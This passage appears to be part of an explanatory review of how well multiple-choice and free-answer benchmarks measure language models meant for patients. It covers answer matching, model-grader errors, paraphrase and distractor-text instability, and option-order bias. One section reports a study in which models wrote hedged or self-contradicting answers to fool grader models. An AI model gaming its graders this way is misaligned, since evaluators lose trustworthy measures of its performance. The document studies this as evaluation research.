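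A chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks, including whether another model could predict the answer from the reasoning and whether the reasoning mentioned clues they planted. The results were good enough for them to treat the reasoning as soft evidence. They could not rule out that test items had leaked into the training data, although none of the reconstructed questions matched an original word for word. Almost half of TruthfulQA's items are online, so memorization is a serious alternative explanation for the results on that benchmark.

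Their argument is a good reason not to treat every correct options-only answer as a defect in the model, since reconstructing a missing question takes knowledge and reasoning. But for someone who wants to predict how a model will answer patients, clever use of the options is as much of a problem as shallow use, because patients don't provide options. The difference between clever and shallow use matters more to people who write test items. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. This strategy no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

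### Repairing the format or replacing it

Researchers broadly agree on these flaws but disagree about what to do next. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue for reforming multiple choice. They accept that it is a poor general standard. By their estimate, users ask the model to evaluate or compare something, which resembles choosing an option, in only about 7% of queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations. But they consider multiple choice useful for testing comprehension and knowledge of objective facts, and they point out that open-ended grading is hard to scale and reproduce, and easy to game.

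Several of their proposals come from education:

- Pairs of items can share the same options but have different answers. With "the sun" and "rain" as options, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question can't get both right.
- Scoring can subtract points for wrong answers and let models abstain. With four options, a penalty of one third of a point makes the expected gain from blind guessing zero.
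- Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models do better on an item than strong ones, its marked answer may be wrong.
- Models can explain their choice, so that graders see when a correct letter has a bad justification.

Balepur and colleagues also recommend free-answer versions of existing items. Chandak and colleagues go further and argue that free answers should become the main way to evaluate models. In their method, answer matching, the tested model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

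They first tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with that program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice results reached 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements, the model answered correctly only when it was given the options.

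People graded the free answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and recent models agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Some chat models ranked higher on free answers than on multiple choice, while several open models ranked lower. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

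The method doesn't work for every item. Many questions are unclear without their options, and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues removed both kinds, which eliminated more than half of their items and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. In medicine, "What is the most likely cause?" may be usable as it is, while "Which of the following is the best next step?" needs rewriting. A single reference answer also can't determine whether a summary or a piece of advice is good. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, because a model that does well only when a language model grades it may have learned to give answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

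The free-answer score is the better starting point for deployment decisions when questions have one clear answer and users will write in their own words. The multiple-choice score is still useful as a check, and the gap between the two scores helps show how much the answer options help the model.

### Errors made by model graders

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models write answers that were needlessly long, that offered several possibilities when the model was unsure, or that stated the right answer and later contradicted it. These tricks generally lowered scores. Matchers that had to choose "correct" or "incorrect" were harder to fool than those that could give partial credit. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, a very small matcher, which gave inflated scores on GPQA Diamond and sometimes accepted every answer in a subset. The models followed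 fixed instructions, so a model that learned from a matcher's responses might be better at fooling it.

Graders also make errors on honest answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes how these errors depend on what the grader receives. Exact text matching misses many correct answers. Models that grade without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, while models given only the reference answer mark down correct answers that it doesn't include.

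Model graders agree with humans more closely in some subjects than in others. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two human graders on 400 short answers and found chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.93. Agreement was highest in mathematics and lowest for questions with ambiguous reference answers. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the model grader's agreement with two human reviewers was 0.69 and 0.64, while the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.82. The model grader's most common error was to give credit that the humans refused.

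In law, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite tendency. The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but it wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. The model grader gave GPT-4o 62.1%, while human graders would have given it 72.0%. This ten-point difference is as large as the grading error in the worked example, which raised E from 0.05 to 0.125. Before relying on such a gap, testers should grade a sample of their own model's answers by hand and count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

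## Counting changed answers question by question

A benchmark score, with or without answer options, is an average over many items, each asked in one wording. The score can stay the same after a rewording while the answers to individual items change, as in the example of the two imaginary models with 90% accuracy. A patient usually asks a question once, in his own words, so a steady average doesn't help him if his phrasing produces an error.

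### Five items in four wordings

Suppose a tester writes three paraphrases of each of five items and runs the model once on every version. In this grid, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Item | Original | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
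| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

Accuracy is 80% in the original wording and 75% over all 20 answers. Variant 4 also gives 80%, so a tester who compared only the two totals would see no change. But the model went from right to wrong on item 3 and from wrong to right on item 5, which makes two flips among five items.

Write Yᵢⱼ for the entry for item i in variant j, and N for the number of items. Then

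all-variants accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ Yᵢⱼ = 2/5 = 40%

at-least-one-variant accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Yᵢⱼ = 5/5 = 100%.

The minimum is 1 only if the model got every version of the item right, as it did for items 1 and 2. The maximum is 1 if it got any version right.

The consistency rate is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer in every variant, right or wrong. To compute it, a tester normally needs to know which answers the model chose as well as whether they were correct, because a model that always gets an item wrong may pick different wrong options. In this grid, the model answers every item correctly at least once, so an item can be consistent only if the model gets it right in every variant. Only items 1 and 2 meet that condition, so the rate is also 40%. Cocchieri and colleagues use all-variants accuracy and the consistency rate in ReMedQA, calling them ReAcc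 and ReCon.

These measures depend on how many variants the tester writes. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each variant correctly, its all-variants accuracy is about 66% with four variants and 35% with ten. At-least-one-variant accuracy rises as variants are added. Someone who guesses at random among four options, guessing again for each of four variants, will get at least one right on about 68% of the items. High at-least-one-variant accuracy on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the answers.

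### Splitting the variation between items and wordings

A model may get mixed results because some items are too hard for it or because its answers depend on the wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance. If Ȳᵢ is the share of variants in which the model gets item i right, then

Var(Y) = Varᵢ(Ȳᵢ) + (1/N) Σᵢ Ȳᵢ(1 − Ȳᵢ).

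The first term measures how much the items differ from one another, and the second how much the results differ within an item.

In the grid, the five shares are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.75. Their squared distances from the mean are 0.0625, 0.0625, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.075. The variance within each item, Ȳᵢ(1 − Ȳᵢ), is 0 for items 1 and 2 and 0.1875 for the other three, which averages 0.1125. The two averages add up to 0.1875, which equals 0.75 × 0.25, the variance of any set of ones and zeros with a mean of 0.75. The prompt share of variance is 0.1125/0.1875, or 60%.

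The prompt share can be high even when few answers change. If a model gets 98 of 100 items right in every wording and the other two right in half of the wordings, the variance within items is 0.005 and the total variance is 0.0099. The prompt share is then about 51%, although the all-variants accuracy is 98%. The share is high because the variation between items is also very small. Reports should therefore give the prompt share beside the all-variants accuracy, especially for benchmarks where strong models score close to the maximum.

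### When a changed answer is only chance

The grid cannot show that the wording caused the changes. Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of getting item 3 right in any wording. The most likely result over four variants is then three correct answers, as in the grid. The results for item 4 also fit a 75% chance, and those for item 5 fit a 25% chance. In that case the whole 60% would be sampling noise, the variation from the random choice of tokens.

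Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they treat their figure for the effect of wording as an upper bound. Random variation between runs can be large. If s is the chance of a correct answer, two runs of an identical prompt differ in correctness with probability 2s(1 − s), which is 50% when s is 0.5 and still 18% when s is 0.9.

Repeated runs separate the two explanations. Suppose the tester runs each version of item 3 twenty times. If the model is right 15 times in every version, the wording makes no visible difference. If it is right 20 times in three versions and never in the fourth, the wording decides the answer. Accuracy on the item is 75% either way. The variance now has three parts:

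Var(Y) = variation between items + variation between wordings of an item + variation between runs of one wording.

The last part is the average of sᵢⱼ(1 − sᵢⱼ), where sᵢⱼ is the chance of a correct answer to item i in variant j.

Twenty runs still leave some noise in each estimate. For an item with s = 0.5, the difference between 20 runs in one wording and 20 in another has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the two results will differ by roughly 13 points on average even if the wording has no effect. A tester who adds up such differences over hundreds of items without correcting for chance will find instability in any model that samples its answers.

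*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random sources of variation, which are the choice of items, prompt variants and runs, from fixed choices such as the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens), the model and the scoring method. Averaging over more items, variants and runs reduces only the random variation. Extra runs at one temperature don't show what would happen at another, so the tester has to try other settings and report how much the result depends on them. The prompt variants should keep the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same, because otherwise a change of format can look like an effect of wording.

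Some researchers avoid sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. If the system is otherwise deterministic, any change in the answer must then come from the changed input. But a single output no longer shows how close the decision was. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a trivial rewording may reverse them, yet the model gives the same output as it would if the first answer had a probability of 99%. If patients will use the model at an ordinary temperature, the repeated runs should use that temperature too.

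Repeated runs also help when comparing models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question removes much of the data noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. In Wang's example, two models have accuracy near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An ordinary comparison of one run each can establish only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

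Across many benchmarks and model pairs, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in such paired comparisons, so repeating runs is often an easier way to gain precision than adding questions. Repeated runs make the estimate of average accuracy more precise, but they don't make the model's answers more consistent for a patient, who gets an answer from a single run.

### Meaningless text in front of the question

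Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured changes on individual questions, using repeated runs and a correction for noise. They made up 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, removed any common English words, and joined the rest into ten blocks of 10,000 tokens each. They placed a block before each question as a separate message. The text is meaningless, so it gives no reason to change an answer.

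The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). The models wrote free-form answers on the last two. There were 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice per block, at a temperature of 1. The models used no reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed, and gpt-5.4-mini graded the responses.

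For item i, let sᵢ₀ be the chance of a correct answer without the text and sᵢⱼ the chance with block j. With M = 10 blocks, the change is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀.

The average of Δᵢ over all items is the change in accuracy that an ordinary test would find. Instability ignores the direction of each change:

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the most negative Δᵢ, which is 50 questions in a set of 500.

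Chance alone would make both measures positive, since one discards the sign and the other selects the worst results. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew one pretend baseline and ten pretend blocks only from the answers given without added text. Any instability between these groups had to be noise. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and subtracted the average from their results. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the uncorrected worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points, of which 10.6 were noise.

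The table gives corrected results for three of the models on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy is in percent and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
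| gpt-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | GPQA Diamond | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

The average change is the gains minus the losses, and instability is the gains plus the losses, so we can roughly estimate gains and losses from the two figures. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, gains and losses were both about 2.2 points and cancelled out. For Mistral-Large-3, gains were about 2.4 points and losses about 6. Many small changes in probability could add up to an instability of 8.3 without 8.3% of the answers flipping. Here, though, the 10% of items that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of all change.

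Accuracy also fell on free-form answers. On SimpleQA, Mistral-Large-3 lost 1.8 points on average and 51.6 in its worst tenth, while gpt-5.5 lost 0.9 and 11.0. The losses were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, but both models had little accuracy to lose there, since gpt-5.5 was right only 12.9% of the time and Mistral-Large-3 only 5.1%.

Some answers changed even on simple questions. One was to calculate 22 / 2 + 9. Without the gibberish, gpt-5.4 first gave 19, then worked out 20 and corrected itself. With the gibberish, it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19 and stopped. Another question was to pick a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z without the gibberish and E, the right answer, with it.

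Because the worst tenth is chosen from noisy results, Zhang and colleagues also split the runs in half, using one half to pick the worst items and the other to measure the loss. On MMLU-Pro, the loss was 12.0 points for gpt-5.5, 23.5 for gpt-4.1 and 51.8 for Mistral-Large-3. These figures are slightly higher than those in the table, so the selection does not explain the large losses.

### Which items change

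Questions that caused trouble for one model were not especially likely to cause trouble for a second. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' item-level changes was 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02). Noise cannot explain the lack of correlation. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average, so each model had its own fairly stable set of affected items. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. A list of one model's fragile questions is therefore of little use for testing another model.

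For gpt-5.4, the size of the change had almost no relation to whether other models judged the question ambiguous. It correlated modestly (rank correlation 0.21) with how uncertain the model was on the question initially. Running the original question repeatedly can therefore identify some of the questions at risk of changing, but not whether the model will do better or worse on them.

Ten tokens of gibberish caused some instability. For gpt-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. The affected items also changed with the length of the gibberish. In gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those from 100 tokens but at only 0.08 with those from 10,000. A test with short additions may therefore miss the items that fail in a long conversation.

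People don't normally send chatbots pages of random letters, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random webpages, random real tokens, and a history of unrelated questions and answers, using gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. All three caused instability. The unrelated questions and answers caused the most, and they are also the closest to ordinary use, in which someone might ask about a rash after a long exchange about something else.

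Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Moving gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort brought a similarly sharp drop, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, and the remaining failures often came from solving a different problem or applying the wrong rule. The figures in the table therefore overstate how unreliable a model is when it reasons before answering, and a buyer should test with the reasoning setting that patients will get.

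In another respect, the figures are too low, because Δᵢ is an average over ten blocks of irrelevant text and misses differences between their effects. If one block raises the chance of a correct answer and another lowers it by as much, the item counts as unchanged.

### The same question in other words

Patients always choose their own wording, whether or not the conversation contains irrelevant text. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, a selection from MATH. The models wrote free answers, so the results don't depend on answer options. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

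The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases, instructing it to change the structure or tone but keep the meaning. They discarded versions that shared too many words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each remaining version was exactly equivalent to the original question, and a separate program to check that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The researchers used deterministic decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, to rule out sampling noise.

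Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of the original and never more than 7.3 points away. This fits the multiple-choice results of Romanou and colleagues, in which paraphrases lowered accuracy less than typos and other word-level changes did. All-variants accuracy was much lower, as the results for GPT-4.1 show.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | All-variants accuracy |
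|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

Faghih and colleagues also took the majority answer across the wordings of each item and compared it with the answer to the original. On SimpleQA, the majority answer was wrong for 11.3% of the items that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, and right for 7.2% of those it had originally answered incorrectly. Accuracy lost 4.3 points and gained 4.4, so it went from 38.3% to 38.4%.

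The mismatch rate is their term for the share of items on which the vote differs from the original answer. It doesn't count changes that affect only a minority of an item's wordings. In the grid of five items, the majority agrees with the original on every item, so the mismatch rate is zero, although three items have mixed results. A patient who uses one of the minority wordings still gets a different answer.

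For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the mismatch rate was 23.1%, although the vote and the original answers had the same accuracy. The researchers graded responses to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch. The paper's breakdown implies that only about 11% of the items changed between correct and not correct. The other half of the mismatches are not flips, but they still matter because a patient is better off with an honest refusal than with a false answer.

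The share of items on which a model gave conflicting answers has a similar problem. The paper reports a share of up to 47%, and 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, but its more detailed results for the same model and benchmark imply about 26%, which also fits the drop from 94.0% to 70.0% in the table. All-variants accuracy is therefore the safer figure to quote.

GPT-4.1's 70.0% on the all-variants test is probably too low, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the question. On GSM8K, people agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time, and each item had about 8.4 paraphrases. If the other 7.6% had all changed the meaning, and these errors were spread at random, about half of the items would have at least one faulty paraphrase, which is enough to make an item fail the test.

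A stricter check, in which a second model also had to accept each paraphrase, raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. With GPT-5 as the second model, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 18% for Qwen3 0.6B. The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. The general pattern does hold, but better paraphrases removed a third to a half of the apparent instability in the two stronger models. A clinician should review the paraphrases in any such test of medical questions, because a small change, such as "for three days" to "for a few days", may change the right answer.

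Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned first. Qwen3 32B got 65.2% of TruthfulQA items right in the original wording and 44.1% right in every wording. With reasoning, the figures were 81.8% and 69.8%. Reasoning again reduced the inconsistency, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 12.

### Asking the model to paraphrase first

Many models had much higher at-least-one-variant accuracy than ordinary accuracy. Faghih and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had knowledge they did not always retrieve. The argument is stronger here than it would be for multiple-choice questions, because a model is unlikely to guess the right name or date without a list of options.

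They tried to recover this knowledge with a prompt that tells the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and then give one answer. With this prompt, six of seven models gave more correct answers on a subset of SimpleQA, though the gains were small. Most of the models also attempted more questions.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Incorrect, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
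|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

With the method, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from about 19% to 15%. GPT-4o was the only model that gave fewer correct answers, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 45% to 49%. GPT-4.1 improved modestly, with almost no increase in errors. For the weaker models, the method mainly replaced refusals with false answers, which would be a change for the worse in a medical service. The researchers did not report whether the method makes answers more consistent across wordings, as it was meant to.

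### Paraphrasing the answer options

Cloze scoring compares the probabilities of the options' own words, so the wording of the options also matters. A model may have learned the right answer and still give it a low probability because the item's author phrased it unusually. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ParaEval to address this. Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five alternative phrasings of every option, including the distractors. The scoring program then computes the probability of each phrasing and picks the option with the most probable one.

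To test the idea, the researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on English text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back, so both saw roughly the same facts in different words. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, the first scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. With ParaEval, the scores were 70.4% and 70.3%. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from phrasing, though translating the text twice may also have lost some information.

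Again, more of the English model's answers changed than its drop of 1.9 points suggests. It went from wrong to right on 102 items and from right to wrong on 149, together about a tenth of the test. On one item about identifying a mineral, the model gave the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", a very low probability, but chose it once it could also read "Streak test". On another item, the model went from right to wrong. It had preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up", but with the parallel phrasings "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it found the two almost equally probable and chose the wrong one, so its first answer had probably depended more on the phrasing than on physics.

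Some paraphrases are not neutral. For example, "streak test" names a standard way to identify minerals, so it may give the model a clue that the original description lacked. Janeiro and colleagues had people check only 20 paraphrases in each language, but found that paraphrases written by GPT and Gemini models led to broadly similar results, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from one model's style.

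The same sensitivity appeared in four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. When the researchers paraphrased only the correct options, scores rose by 5 to 9 points. This is an unfair advantage, so the incorrect options need paraphrasing too. When they paraphrased all the options, the gaps between the models' English and Spanish scores shrank by only 14 to 32%.

ParaEval is useful for comparing models during training, when developers often use cloze scoring because it takes little compute. Its score resembles at-least-one-variant accuracy, since it credits each option for its best phrasing. Janeiro and colleagues used the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model has the knowledge in any form. Someone preparing a chatbot for patients needs to know how well it answers questions as patients phrase them, so all-variants accuracy on the questions is the better measure for that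 purpose.

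## Changing the order, labels and form of the options

ParaEval changes the wording of the answer options. Testers can also keep the wording and change the order of the options, their labels, or what the model is asked to do with them. In the MedQA case about the man with painful urination, chlamydia is option A. A model that recognises the disease should choose it as readily when it is option D or has no letter.

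*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of a model that fails this test. The researchers gave Phi-3-mini, a small open model, a school science question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. Heat was option A, and the model chose A. When the researchers rotated the options so that heat came under B, C and D in turn, the model still chose A every time. In those three versions, it assigned 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability to heat and the rest to option A.

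### What testers change

| Change | The MedQA case afterwards | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle or rotate the options | Chlamydia moves to B, C or D | Preference for a place or a letter |
| Put all correct answers in one place | Chlamydia is at D, like the correct answer to every other item | Strength of that preference |
| Replace the letters | The options carry numbers, Roman numerals or rare symbols | Dependence on familiar labels |
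| Remove the letters | The model writes out "Chlamydia trachomatis" | Dependence on any label |
| Replace the right answer | "None of the provided options" stands in for chlamydia | Whether the model notices that no listed disease fits |
| Ask for the wrong options | The model must name lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis | Whether it can reject each distractor |

Replacing the right answer or asking for the wrong ones changes the task, whereas reordering or relabelling the options does not, and a model can fail the new task for reasons unrelated to stability. *MCQFormatBench* (Takizawa, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2025) includes items such as "Which option is not 'washing machines', 'books', or 'music'?", where the remaining option was politics. These items require no knowledge of the subject, yet Llama 3 70B got only 69.7% of them right and GPT-4 87.2%. Shuffling the options of ordinary MMLU questions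 barely changed Llama 3 70B's average, from 80.2% to 80.7%.

### Early results

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to find the orders that helped and hurt each model most. On logical deduction, the gap between the best and worst orders was 13 percentage points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT. An ordinary shuffle would produce smaller differences because it mixes helpful and harmful orders.

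In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled MMLU's answer options twice and counted the items that a model got right in both the original and a shuffled version. Llama 3 70B Instruct got 80.3% of items right in the original version and 75.3% right in both; for Falcon 40B Instruct, the figures were 54.7% and 39.8%. Despite the paper's title, these figures don't show a loss of accuracy, because the count can never exceed the original score and leaves out items that a model got right only after a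 shuffle. The gap was largest in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. More than 95% of MMLU items list their options in a logical order, such as ascending numbers, so shuffling may have made some items harder to follow.

Changes of this kind can alter rankings. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that some of 11 models moved by up to eight places on MMLU under three separate changes: replacing the option letters with rare symbols, fixing the position of the correct answer, and using cloze scoring. To test shuffling alone, the study used three subjects with about 300 items, after editing options that depend on their position, such as "all of the above". Yi 6B dropped from third place to ninth, while the top two models kept their places. Eight of the 11 models scored between 33% and 41% after the shuffle, so small shifts in score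 were enough to reorder them.

### A preference for a place or for a letter

In an ordinary item B always comes second, so a model that chooses B too often may favour either the letter or the place. Zheng and colleagues use "token bias" to mean extra probability for a letter and "position bias" to mean extra probability for a place. To measure the two together, they computed the model's accuracy when the correct answer was at A, at B and so on, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies, which would be close to zero for an unbiased model.

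GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias toward particular options measured 5.5 points on MMLU. Scrambling the letters, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom, hardly changed the bias (5.1). Removing the letters and having the model write out its choice reduced it to 1.0. The researchers concluded that most of the bias came from the letters.

That conclusion is weaker for the open models. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B still showed a clear bias toward certain positions when the options had no letters. Removing the letters also meant scoring these models by the probability of each option's text, so the labels and the scoring method changed together. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The bias changed unpredictably in both cases, and they could not determine how much labels and positions each contributed.

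Counting how often a model chooses each letter may not reveal a preference for certain positions. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models choose between candidate answers to questions about videos. On one benchmark, a weak model tended to choose earlier options, although it did not choose A unusually often. Testers should therefore compare accuracy for each position of the correct answer.

### How PriDe removes the preference

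The simplest correction is to ask each item once in every rotation of its options and average the probabilities the model gives each option's text. Every text then appears once at every letter, so both kinds of bias largely cancel. An item with four options needs four runs this way, compared with 24 for all orders. Zheng and colleagues' method PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) needs extra runs for only a small sample of items.

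PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, a prior preference for that letter and the model's belief in the option beside it:

P(letter i) = (1/Z) · prior(letter i) · belief(option at i)

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Over a full set of rotations, each option appears once beside each letter, so the beliefs contribute the same amount to every letter's average log probability. Any difference that remains between the letters must come from the prior:

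prior(letter i) ∝ exp(average over rotations of log P(letter i)).

Suppose an item has only two options, chlamydia and syphilis. With chlamydia at A, the model gives A 80% and B 20%. With syphilis at A, it gives each letter 50%. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316 for B, which rescales to a prior of two thirds for A and one third for B. On a new item, the model gives A 60% and B 40%. Dividing by the prior gives 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, or 43% and 57% after rescaling, so the correction changes the answer from A to B.

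PriDe rotates the options of perhaps 5% of the items, averages the priors from those items, and applies the result to the other 95%, which need one run each. With four options, the whole test takes about 15% more runs than usual. Priors from one subject also worked on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found something similar when they asked models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. The models answered yes for over 94% of the items on which reordering the options had changed their choice. A preference for a letter therefore matters most when two options seem about equally good, and in medicine those may be the cases in which a doctor would want help.

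PriDe requires the probabilities that a model assigns to the option letters. OpenAI did not provide these for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. PriDe also corrects the test score without changing the model, so a doctor who types four suspected diagnoses into a chat window still gets the uncorrected answer.

### How far newer models still show the effect

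The order of the options now has little effect on how the strongest models answer exam questions that they nearly always get right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares original and shuffled versions of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 98.7%, with five items switching between right and wrong, three in one direction and two in the other. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as stable. Across the study, such changes affected 0.5 to 6.2% of items for frontier models and 25 to 30% for small models, whose gains and losses roughly cancelled out. These results may not carry over to harder questions, because a model that scores 99% has few doubtful answers that could change.

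*Selecting or Solving?* found that a weak model favoured earlier options on all five of its video benchmarks. The frontier models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no statistically significant preference for A after correction for the options on offer. The paper still concludes that position bias has shrunk but not disappeared.

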